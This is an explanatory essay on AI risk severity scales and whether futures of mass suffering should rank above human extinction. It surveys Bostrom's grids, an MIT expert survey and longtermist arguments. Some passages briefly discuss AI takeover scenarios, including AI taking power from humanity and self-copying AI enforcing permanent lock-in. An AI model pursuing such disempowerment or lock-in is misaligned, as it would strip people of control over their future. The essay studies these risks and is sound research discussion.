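# Should severity scales rank some AI outcomes as worse than extinction?

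## How severity scales work and where they put extinction

A severity scale rates how bad an outcome would be, using either ordered levels or a numerical score. The Saffir–Simpson scale, for example, sorts hurricanes into five levels by wind speed and describes the damage to houses expected at each level. Researchers now use similar scales for artificial intelligence (AI), where the possible harms range from a leaked database to human extinction.

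Severity scales that include human extinction usually put it at the top, or in a single highest level with everything at least as bad. Extinction here usually means the premature end of humanity with no morally valuable successor. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that a future of vast and lasting suffering would be worse than no future, and that a scale that stops at extinction cannot record the difference. Others defend extinction's place at the top. Some would give suffering more weight without adding a level, and some doubt that one scale can rank both kinds of outcome.

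### Severity, scope and probability

Judging a risk involves three quantities. Probability is how likely the outcome is, scope is how many beings it affects across space and generations, and severity is how badly it affects each of them. A murder is far more severe than a cold that infects everyone, though its scope is only one person.

"Severity" has a narrow meaning and a broad one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supplied much of this field's vocabulary, uses the narrow one in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. There, severity is how badly an event affects the population it reaches, and scope is the size of that population. Most working scales use the word broadly, to mean how bad the whole outcome is. On those scales severity includes scope, so a count of deaths is a measure of severity.

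Ordered levels show which of two outcomes is worse, but not by how much. The gap between levels 4 and 5 may be a thousand times the gap between levels 1 and 2. Numerical scores can show how large these gaps are. They also let analysts compare two policies by multiplying each outcome's score by its probability and adding up the results for each policy.

A numerical scale also needs a zero point, the outcome scored as neither good nor bad. Many writers put it at painless extinction because they think an empty world contains nothing good or bad. A flourishing future then has a positive score, and a future with more misery than happiness has a negative one. Other scales put zero at "no harm done" and count losses from there, which makes extinction a very large loss. Moving the zero adds the same amount to every score, so it never changes which of two policies scores higher. It does change the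 ratios between scores, so whether one outcome is "ten times as bad" as another depends on where zero is. The relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes stay the same wherever zero is, so a comparison of suffering with extinction is safer when it compares gaps.

Where a scale ends matters more. On a scale that measures the share of humanity's future value a catastrophe destroys, extinction scores 100%. That is the maximum only if no possible future is worse than an empty one. A future whose suffering outweighs everything good in it would score above 100%.

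A pooled top level groups together all outcomes at or beyond some point of severity, so the scale doesn't distinguish between them. For example, a scale might have the top level "extinction or worse". Suppose policy A carries a 2% chance of extinction, while policy B carries a 1% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a future in which trillions of beings live in misery with no prospect of relief. The scale scores the two policies equally because each has a 2% chance of a top-level outcome, even though someone who thinks the miserable future is worse than extinction has a reason to choose A, and someone who thinks survival on any terms is better than extinction has a reason to choose B.

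### Bostrom's grids

Much of the present vocabulary comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), which sorted dangers into a grid of six boxes by scope (personal, local or global) and by what Bostrom then called intensity (endurable or terminal). Probability was, in principle, a third dimension. Bostrom used the term "existential risks" for those that were both global and terminal, meaning that they would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

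From the start, the "terminal" category covered any outcome in which the victims die or suffer irreversible damage that radically reduces their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. For one person, Bostrom's examples were death, permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison. For a people, they were genocide and permanent enslavement. An outcome was terminal if recovery was impossible, regardless of how much pain it involved. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years would be extremely horrible but still endurable for humanity as a whole, because humanity could eventually recover. The grid therefore put annihilation and lasting ruin in the same category eleven years before the version that people now cite, and it offered no way to rank one terminal outcome against another.

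An intermediate grid appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. It added a transgenerational level of scope and an "imperceptible" level of intensity. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, objected that the scope axis now mixed space with time, since "personal", "local" and "global" describe how many people an event affects at once, while "transgenerational" describes how long the effects last. For example, the grid has no box for a survivable mutation that one family passes down forever. Torres also pointed out that the grid counts some survivable events as "terminal", although the word means an ending. Torres's replacement separates spatial from temporal scope and keeps "terminal" for literal death or extinction. It does not rank total annihilation against a permanent, survivable disaster, and Torres found it hard to tell which is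 more undesirable.

The 2013 grid is larger. Its scope axis runs through personal, local, global, trans-generational (numerous generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations), and then to "(cosmic)". Its severity axis, which replaces intensity, runs from imperceptible through endurable and crushing to "(hellish)". For a single person, the loss of one hair is imperceptible, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal car crash is crushing. Both of the extreme labels stand in brackets, and the explanatory note under the figure defines neither. For severity, the note gives only these definitions:

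- imperceptible: barely noticeable;
- endurable: significant harm that does not completely ruin quality of life;
- crushing: death, or a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life.

Bostrom explains the bracketed labels in a footnote. A cosmic risk would destroy the potential of our part of the universe to produce intelligent or self-aware beings. He includes hellish severity because, on some theories of value, some states are much worse than nonexistence or death, such as having a horrible incurable disease, so one could in principle extend the axis. He then sets both possibilities aside.

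The definition of existential risk puts extinction and worse outcomes in the same top category. It covers risks of at least crushing severity and at least pan-generational scope, so a painless end to humanity and an eternity of torment for all its descendants both qualify. Maxipok, the rule of thumb Bostrom builds on the concept, is to maximise the chance of any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, so it doesn't rank the two either.

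The paper's own list of existential risks also pools different outcomes. It has four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Bostrom calls the other three comparable to extinction in seriousness, because each would mean a crushing loss for all generations to come. A future of suffering would fit most naturally under flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches its full technological powers but in a way that yields only a small part of the value that was possible. Most of the examples are futures with too little of something good, such as a rich civilisation of machines without consciousness, or minds far less happy than they might have been. A small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem also counts, so the class includes both disappointing futures and agonising ones.

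This omission partly reflects Bostrom's simplifying assumption that people's lives usually have significant positive value, which makes the loss of the future the thing to measure. He also denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, since one could even be beneficial if it prevented another that was certain to come and would have been worse. So he accepts in the 2013 paper that existential catastrophes differ in badness, but his grid has no developed level for showing this.

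Later users of the scale have tended to keep the levels it defines. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, uses the imperceptible, endurable and crushing levels in the caption to its version of the figure. It also lists direct human extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, all as existential risks from AI.

The outcomes that Bostrom bracketed are now discussed as suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. An outcome can fit this definition whether or not humans survive, and the sufferers could be people, animals or digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience). David Althaus and Lukas Gloor introduced the term in a 2016 essay for the research group now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. Max Daniel argued in a 2017 talk that s-risks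 are the worst existential risks.

### The scale in the MIT survey

Bostrom's grids are tools for sorting ideas, but a scale for practical use has to let many people rate many different harms consistently. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, ran a rating exercise of this kind in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

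The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, and experts rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The survey described the levels in ten categories. Five cover tangible damage to infrastructure, property, finances, the environment and people's bodies. The other five cover harmful content, discrimination, human and civil rights, democracy and privacy.

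| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
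| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

This scale starts grouping outcomes together at a much lower level of harm than Bostrom's grid does. Human extinction and an epidemic that kills two million people are both level 5. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the survey, also told experts to rate a risk that could cause several types of harm by the highest level that any of those harms reached. A financial loss of $100 billion in which nobody dies is therefore level 5 as well.

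Saeri and colleagues note that the descriptions at a given level may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Their $100 billion threshold was $10 billion in the first draft, but six experts who tested the survey thought that was too low because some risks already do more damage than that every year. Raising it left a loss of $50 billion without a level. The team decided against adding one because it would have increased the experts' mental effort without a matching gain in precision. Designers of a practical scale therefore have a reason to keep the number of levels small that doesn't depend on any view about extinction.

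The experts gave the top level high probabilities. If governments and companies carry on as they are, the averages were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the centralisation of power, 16.6% for competitive dynamics among developers and 12.8% for false information. Eighteen of the 24 risks were at 10% or more. With what the survey called pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

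None of these figures is a probability of extinction, and one cannot be calculated from them, because the experts assigned their points to level 5 as a whole. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that produced much lower estimates. When "catastrophic" meant 800 million deaths instead of one million, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. In another comparison, forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly 3% over the whole century. The higher death threshold cannot explain all of the difference, because specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. But it would be a very large mistake to read a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome as the chance of extinction.

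The survey also shows that averaging severity levels as if they were numbers can hide differences in the chance of the worst outcomes. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all have a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, but their chances of reaching the top level are 21.5%, 16.6% and 21.0%, respectively. The mean is nearly useless to anyone mainly concerned with the top of the scale, because it treats every step between levels as equal. Moving some probability from "negligible" to "minor" raises the mean as much as moving the same amount from "severe" to "catastrophic".

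The survey's ten categories cover harm to people, their institutions and the environment, but none is specifically for suffering outside humanity. One of the 24 risks was the welfare and rights of AI systems, and the organisers told experts to adapt the human and civil rights category to rate it. Many found that hard, and the team left the results out of the main figures, warning that the low ratings do not mean the experts thought the risk unimportant. One expert thought the risk almost certainly amounts to nothing and put the chance of building systems that can suffer at 0.0001%, but wrote that if it happened, the suffering might be "many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming ever put together". Such an outcome could score at most 5 on the survey's scale, the same as the financial loss.

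How much a low ceiling matters depends on what the scale is used for. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* applies a close relative of this scale, with thirteen categories and the same range from negligible to catastrophic, to reports of past incidents. None of these has come near extinction, so merging the outcomes above a million deaths loses nothing. In a survey about the future, the same merger removes the distinctions this dispute is about.

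### A colour scale built on extinction

Another kind of scale fixes the outcome and grades its probability. Turchin and Denkenberger designed the one in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (2017) to be as easy for the public and politicians to grasp as the Torino scale for asteroid danger. Its six colours depend mainly on the chance that a given cause will bring about human extinction in the next hundred years. White covers risks below 0.00001%, green starts at that level, yellow at 0.001%, orange at 0.1% and red at 10%. Purple means the danger is imminent. Each colour also has a level of response, from doing nothing to putting the economy on a war footing. Turchin and Denkenberger coloured asteroids green, supervolcanoes yellow, full-scale nuclear war orange and AI red.

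Strictly, this scale measures the probability of extinction, so it ranks smaller disasters by their chance of leading to it. Turchin and Denkenberger assume that a global catastrophe, which they define as one that could kill at least a billion people, has at least a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that a collapse of civilisation has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. They present these figures as rough judgments.

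A second version of the scale adds columns for two outcomes larger than human extinction, the end of all life on Earth and the destruction of every civilisation in the visible universe. It ranks the end of all life as worse than human extinction on the grounds that no other civilisation could then arise on Earth. The matrix puts AI that does not share human goals in that column, with a probability of 1% to 10% over the century. In Bostrom's terms, the new columns extend the scope axis towards "cosmic" but do not extend severity, because the worst that happens to anyone in any column is death.

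Turchin and Denkenberger's redrawn version of Bostrom's chart places suffering risks among the outcomes that go beyond extinction. They describe these risks as involving "collective infinite suffering", a much stronger condition than the usual definition, and then call them generally out of scope because, they say, suffering and lost potential have arbitrary definitions that nobody can measure, whereas the death of every human being is a clear event. That is a fair reason to use extinction as a reference point for public communication, but it does not bear on which outcome is worse. They colour smaller disasters, such as a collapse of civilisation, by their chance of ending in extinction, but this method cannot rate a future of endless suffering, which is bad because it does not end.

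*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints. It describes a future by three separate features rather than on a single scale: biological survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful agency. These need not share a scale, and the paper does not combine them into a measure of severity. A world in which a small population survives without power over its own affairs can then differ from extinction without ranking above or below it. But all three features concern what humanity still has or can still do, so two futures could match on all of them even if the beings in one were content and those in the other were in agony.

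## The case for keeping extinction at the top

The main argument for putting extinction at the top is that it would prevent all of humanity's future. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see the biggest step as the one from peace to the first war, because it accounts for nearly all the deaths, but he thought the step from 99% to 100% was very much bigger. Survivors could rebuild, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so the final 1% of deaths would cut off almost all of human history.

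A scale that counts deaths doesn't capture this step. Both wars are level 5 in the MIT survey, and their death tolls differ by about 1%.

### What extinction would cost

Bostrom estimated the size of the loss in his 2013 paper. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, the total is 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million times the number of people alive today. If humanity also settles other star systems and many future minds run as software, his lower estimate is 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Even using the 10¹⁶ figure, cutting the chance of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸).

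The reasoning goes back to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which treats each year of delay in settling space as a loss of lives worth living. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care more about safety than speed, because a catastrophe can eliminate the entire future that a delay would only slightly reduce.

Besides assuming that lives are usually good, Bostrom assumes that value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that the value of a life doesn't depend on when it is lived or on whether the person already exists.

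The assumption that lives are usually good determines whether the answer is positive or negative, and the other assumptions determine its size. If the average future life were bad for whoever lived it, multiplying by 10⁵² would imply that extinction prevents an enormous harm. The calculation therefore supports the claim that losing the future is far worse than any disaster from which humanity recovers, but only if that future would be good on the whole. It doesn't compare extinction with a future of mass suffering, because it assumes that such a future won't happen.

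The same arithmetic explains why Bostrom calls the other classes of catastrophe on his list "of comparable seriousness" to extinction. Suppose humanity never leaves Earth and 10¹⁶ people live there happily. That is only one in 10³⁶ of the 10⁵² lives that were possible, so this future loses almost exactly as much as extinction would.

But this works only for futures whose value is low and positive, which lose somewhat less value than extinction does. If 10⁵² software minds could be happy, they could presumably also be miserable, and a future with as much misery as there could have been happiness would lose twice as much value as extinction. "Comparable" therefore describes the disappointing futures on Bostrom's list much better than the agonising ones.

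Maxipok, the rule of thumb about avoiding existential catastrophe, follows from the size of these numbers. Bostrom contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the least bad worst case. No action removes every chance of extinction, so followers of maximin would choose whatever goes best if extinction is coming anyway, which Bostrom says means they should start partying. His conclusion assumes that extinction is the worst case. If some futures are worse, followers of maximin would instead have to make the very worst of them less bad.

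### Extinction as a benchmark

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves examines how to define the disasters that should be classed with extinction. She defines extinction in close to the usual way, as the premature end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. She specifies a premature end because humanity cannot outlast the universe.

That definition still leaves out outcomes that worry people who study these risks. A nuclear war could permanently reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level. A totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to keep control of the world forever. Extreme climate change could shrink the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. Greaves solves this by using extinction as a benchmark, so that an existential catastrophe is any event about as bad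 as premature extinction, or worse.

One version of the definition can be written as a formula. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question and X the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

where E stands for expected value (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% for α, and thinks 50% would also be reasonable. The left side is how much value the event destroys in expectation, and the bracket on the right is how much extinction would destroy. Greaves prefers a refined version that separates events that cause a loss from those that merely reveal one, but it uses the same benchmark.

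Both sides of the formula are differences, so the definition works wherever the zero point is. It also sets no upper limit on the loss. An event that destroyed five times as much expected value as extinction would qualify, and dividing the left side by the bracket would give it a score of 5. Greaves uses the formula only to decide which events are existential catastrophes, but it could also be used to rank them.

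Greaves warns that the benchmark fails if extinction isn't very bad. If extinction would make no difference to expected value, the right side of the formula is zero, and any event that makes the future even slightly worse counts as an existential catastrophe. If extinction would be an improvement, the right side is negative, and even events that do no harm count.

People can reach such a view in several ways. Some approaches to population ethics give no clear reason to regret that future people never exist. Others prioritize reducing suffering over happiness so strongly that extinction may not count as bad. Some writers think humanity harms other species so much that its early end would be good even if we simply add up everyone's welfare, including that of animals. Greaves points out that people with these views would still want to call a permanent tyranny an existential catastrophe. They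 would need some other benchmark, and she leaves open what it should be.

Greaves notes that the argument that extinction is bad doesn't have to rest on adding up welfare, and that some philosophers defend it on quite different grounds. So someone who rejects Bostrom's calculation can still accept extinction as the benchmark.

### Whether futures fall into two groups

Putting every outcome at least as bad as extinction in a single level would lose little information if those outcomes were about equally bad. Bostrom defended a similar idea in a 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful if the likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, rather than being spread continuously between the two.

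William MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026) call this idea Dichotomy in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They measure a future by the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, nearly all the probability falls in two clusters, one of low or near-zero value and the other of high positive value, and no action can move outcomes outside them. If futures within each cluster also differ little in value, the only important thing anyone can do for the long-term future is to shift probability from the low cluster to the high one, which is roughly what maxipok recommends.

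MacAskill and Assadi test this by splitting the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 0 marks what happens if someone wastes their time and money, and 1 marks what happens if they take the action. The change in expected value is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first part comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and the second from changing how well things go if no catastrophe happens. Under Dichotomy, the second part is always small compared with the first.

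In their example of a case where it isn't small, terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the government even though, if the future is worth 100 units, the government adds 1 unit by preventing extinction and subtracts 5 by making survival worse.

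Whether such cases are common depends on whether futures cluster. One reason to expect clustering is that, as Bostrom suggested, many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually converge on the best path. A civilisation good enough to reach 1% of the possible value might then be bound to reach 90%.

Against this, MacAskill and Assadi imagine an immortal dictator with permanent control of the world. The dictator might never discover what is good, might discover it and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them. Some selfish desires, such as the wish to live as long as possible, have no natural limit, so defenders of convergence can't assume that very rich people will run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest on moral aims. People can also be sincerely mistaken about morality, and might fill the galaxy with temples to their god.

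The dictator is the paper's most relevant example for the top of a severity scale, because MacAskill and Assadi allow that the resulting society could be anything from maximally good to maximally bad. A ruler who wanted to cause harm could be as secure as one who wanted to do good. The example shows that lasting survival could in principle be far worse than extinction, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

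Futures might also cluster if there is a limit to how good a world can be. A world where a hundred billion people live freely and happily at any one time, without war or needless suffering, might already be close to that limit. If so, most futures that avoid disaster might end up close to it too. The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving futures to come near it, but high enough that today's world does not. MacAskill and Assadi also argue that there is no matching limit to how bad a world can be, in which case the terrible futures would not cluster.

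MacAskill and Assadi's third possible basis for Dichotomy is that the best use of resources may produce vastly more value than almost any other likely use. A civilisation would then either devote itself to that use or achieve comparatively little. Some evidence suggests that experiences can differ very widely in how good they are. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests smaller differences. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. Their formal statement of the claim compares only uses of resources that have positive value, so it could establish that mediocre futures are close to zero in value, but it doesn't cover cruel ones.

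Two further objections apply whichever of these reasons someone accepts. Different groups may divide the resources of space. If groups with good values control 30% of the resources and the others produce nothing of value, the future is about 30% as good as it could be, which is far from either cluster. If some of the others use their share to create suffering, the total could be anywhere from slightly good to extremely bad.

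A reader of *Against Maxipok*, the shorter version of the paper, replied that dividing resources among a vast number of groups would have the opposite effect. Good and bad territories would average out, so most surviving futures would have similar total value, and the main task would again be to avoid extinction before the division. This is right if the groups' values vary independently, but the errors will not cancel out if the groups all inherit their values from a few early AI systems or governments.

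The other general objection is that we are uncertain which distribution is right. Someone who gives equal weight to a two-cluster distribution and an even spread should expect a mixture of the two, which has plenty of probability in the middle. Dichotomy could still hold if the best futures were enormously better under the two-cluster hypothesis, because that hypothesis would then dominate the average. But by the same reasoning, even more extreme hypotheses would dominate that one, and MacAskill and Assadi think that someone who applied this reasoning consistently would end up with no finite expected value.

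Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that the paper attacks a stronger principle than the one people use. He argued that maxipok is a heuristic, so one wrong answer does not refute it, and it should be judged by whether it does better than the alternatives. He also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lasting changes that take civilisation away from the best outcomes leave it with less than 10% of the value it could have had, and so count as existential catastrophes. This is a reasonable defence of maxipok as a guide to action, but a weaker defence of a pooled top level, because "less than 10%" includes every outcome with negative value.

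### Where negative futures drop out

A pooled top level depends only on the lower half of Dichotomy, the claim that catastrophes are all about equally bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* mostly criticizes the upper half. Evidence that many futures lie between extinction and utopia supports adding detail below the top of the scale, but it doesn't show whether anything belongs above extinction.

The two-part formula is also limited because it gives every catastrophe the same fixed value. To allow catastrophes to differ, let J be the expected value of the future if one occurs. The first part must then use the gap between K₀ and J₀, and the formula needs a third part, (1 − P₁) × (J₁ − J₀), for changes in how bad catastrophes are. Suppose the chance of catastrophe stays at 10%, but someone replaces a future worth −50 units with painless extinction, worth zero. The expected gain is 5 units, equal to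 the loss from the world government, but the original formula leaves it out.

*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from Forethought, which also published the MacAskill and Assadi paper, treats negative futures differently. It sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, and estimates the value of the future by multiplying two numbers. Surviving (S) is the chance of avoiding a future of near-zero value this century, and Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if such a future is avoided. "Near zero" means within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. A future of intense mass suffering is far below zero, so the model counts it as surviving.

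Such a future lowers F, but F is an average, so a positive score doesn't rule one out. An F of 10% could mean that every surviving future is a tenth as good as the best one, or that there is a 55% chance of the best future and a 45% chance of one as far below extinction as the best is above it. The model also assumes that F is positive, so that raising the chance of survival is worthwhile.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) measures value with gambles, and again extinction is the reference point. If a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is preferable to a guarantee of some other future, then the best future is more than twice as good as that other future. The method could be extended to bad futures by comparing certain extinction with a gamble between the best future and a bad one, and asking how high the chance of the bad one could be before extinction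 became preferable.

MacAskill (2025) explains in *Better Futures* that the series is about improving good futures, and that suffering risks might be the top priority for people with some values. He estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about four to ten times the weight of good things. He still suspects that work on good futures is usually more valuable, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than the creation of bad things and because suffering risks are hard to reduce. This judgment about where to direct effort is compatible with thinking that the worst futures are much worse than extinction. Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, said in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill set negative futures aside to keep the argument focused, and did not regard them as very unlikely or unworthy of attention.

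One commenter on *Against Maxipok* argued directly against worrying about outcomes worse than extinction. If a life is worse than nothing when the one living it would rather die, then a future where people can end their own lives should rarely contain many such lives. The commenter made an exception for suffering deliberately created as a threat. The exception should be wider, since farm animals don't have that choice now, and a digital mind might not have it if somebody else controlled the computer it ran on.

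### Whether only extinction lasts

Extinction might also deserve a special place because it is permanent, while the effects of most other events fade. Michelle Hutchinson (2026) takes this view seriously in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* Longtermists hold that effects on the very distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Hutchinson thinks it is extremely hard to affect that future predictably, but extinction looks like a clear exception. Dictatorships, by contrast, have often ended when the dictator died.

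The strongest form of the claim is that nothing short of the end of civilisation makes a lasting difference. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would justify maximising the chance that human-originating civilisation survives, which is a narrower rule than maxipok. Under that rule, preventing an AI takeover would not be a priority even if the AI killed everyone, because a civilisation that began with humans would continue without them.

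MacAskill and Assadi think outcomes other than extinction could also be permanent. An AI system could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare later versions with the originals, so it could enforce a constitution for as long as civilisation exists. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to capture, in which case the first division of space could also be permanent. They consider it at least as likely that such arrangements will become fixed this century as that humanity will go extinct. Hutchinson accepts that AI could make permanent dictatorship more plausible and now gives such risks somewhat more priority, but is unsure how much more they should get.

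This dispute affects how probable lasting misery is. A severity scale doesn't measure probability, so even if permanent misery were much less likely than extinction, that would be no reason to rank it lower.

### A danger people can agree on

The practical case for keeping extinction as the top level is that extinction is easier to define than the point at which some other loss becomes permanent. This argument does not require any theory of value. Greaves gives the example of a dictatorship that AI has made impossible to overthrow. Only the rulers' inner circle knows this, and everyone else still reasonably hopes that the resistance will win. Nobody outside the circle could assign that regime to the right level of a scale.

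People with very different values can also agree that extinction would be terrible. One reply to *Against Maxipok* observed that the United States, China and Russia might promise not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. A scale that ranked kinds of dystopia would invite similar disagreements, because governments may differ on whether a given regime is a stable order or a tyranny.

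People also have a very strong wish to avoid extinction. Using the US government's value of roughly $10 million for preventing one death, Forethought calculates that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country. It finds no comparable demand for making the distant future better. This willingness to pay comes from people's concern for their own lives, so it doesn't depend on 10⁵² future minds or on any view about whether their lives would be good. For the same reason, it isn't evidence about how extinction compares with a future of mass suffering, which the calculation doesn't include.

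With AI, extinction is harder to define than it first appears. MacAskill, replying to Hutchinson, argued that humans would probably survive in most cases where AI takes power from them, because keeping the species alive would take a tiny share of the solar system's resources, so even a slight reason to do it could be enough. He put the chance that humanity would survive past 2100 after losing control at more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or higher. He gave a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 would stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars.

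Under Greaves's definition, the death of every human might not count as extinction in the morally important sense if the machines that remained were conscious and living well, or went on to create others who were. It would count if the machines had no experiences and created no one who did. We would have to judge which of these had happened, even though the two worlds could look identical from the outside.

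## The case for levels above extinction

Ranking some futures as worse than extinction doesn't require giving suffering any special weight. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) score a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and someone who never exists as 0. If the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones, the total is below zero, so the future is worse than one with nobody in it.

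### The argument from equal weights

Spelled out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A future with nobody in it has a value of zero.
2. Some lives are so bad that their value is below zero.
3. Happiness and suffering count equally, and the value of a future is the sum over everyone who ever lives in it.
4. A future could contain much more suffering than happiness.
5. A severity scale should separate outcomes that differ greatly in value.

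The first four imply that some possible futures are much worse than extinction. Together with the fifth, they imply that a severity scale should have at least one level above extinction.

People who think extinction is bad in itself, and not only because of the happiness it prevents, reject premise 1. They might regard the end of human culture as a loss even though nobody would be left to miss it. On this view, an empty future has negative value, but a future of suffering could still be worse, unless the end of humanity is worse than any amount of suffering.

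Someone who believes that any life is better than none rejects premise 2. Sotala and Gloor counter with a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The patients were mostly predicting how these conditions would feel, but some people in countries that allow voluntary euthanasia do choose to die. This is good evidence that parts of a life can be worse than death, but weaker evidence about whole lives, because a person who wants to die at 80 may still be glad to have lived.

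Premise 3 has opponents on both sides, but the argument doesn't require happiness and suffering to have equal weight. If w is the weight of suffering relative to happiness, a future with total happiness H and total suffering S has a value of H − wS, which is negative whenever S is greater than H/w. People with asymmetric views, who set w above 1, would rank a future below extinction at a lower level of suffering. Someone who thinks happiness matters ten times as much as suffering would do so only if there were more than ten times as much suffering as happiness, but would still have to rank some imaginable futures below extinction. The more serious opponents of premise 3 refuse to add up welfare across lives at all. A believer in rights who takes this view could still condemn a world whose inhabitants suffer enormously and cannot escape, but would need another way to compare it with an empty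 one.

Premise 4 is about what is possible, however unlikely. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in terrible conditions, their suffering would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, though this doesn't show that suffering could exceed happiness. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) imagines computers built to produce as much pleasure or as much pain as possible from each unit of energy. If the two are equally efficient, as Shulman argues, the worst possible future is about as far below extinction as the best is above it. Simon Knutsson replied that energy use is not the only constraint, and that hardware for producing pain might be cheaper or easier to make. On either view, premise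 4 is true if digital minds can suffer at all.

Designers who want a short and usable scale can accept the first four premises and reject the fifth, as the MIT team might. Bostrom can accept all five. Sotala and Gloor filled in the "hellish" column that he had left undeveloped. In their simplified version of his grid, the hellish outcome for one person is extended torture followed by death, and for everyone it is a "global hellscape", one step more severe than extinction.

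### Worst, but not necessarily first

*S-risks* (Daniel, 2017) introduces the idea of s-risks with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. Matt's job is to persuade uploaded human minds to run their owners' homes. When one of them, Greta, refuses, he speeds up her experience of time so that she spends many months in solitary confinement while a few seconds pass for him. He doesn't want her to suffer, only to obey. One upload's suffering is far too little to count as an s-risk, but treating an enormous population of uploads the same way would be enough.

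Daniel argued that s-risks, or risks of suffering on a cosmic scale, go beyond extinction in both scope and severity. They could affect sentient life throughout the universe, whereas extinction would affect all future human generations. A future of suffering would lack everything valuable, as extinction would, and would also contain things that are bad in themselves. Daniel compared a fatal car crash with being tortured for the rest of one's life with no chance of escape. Daniel also pointed out that many people think hens in battery cages have lives so bad that it would be better not to breed them.

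The claim that s-risks are the worst existential risks is partly true by definition, as Daniel acknowledged, because he defined them as having the greatest possible scope and severity. But an outcome can meet his formal definition, which is the usual one, even if most of the universe is happy. Such an outcome is by definition terrible for those who suffer in it, but the outcome as a whole isn't necessarily worse than extinction.

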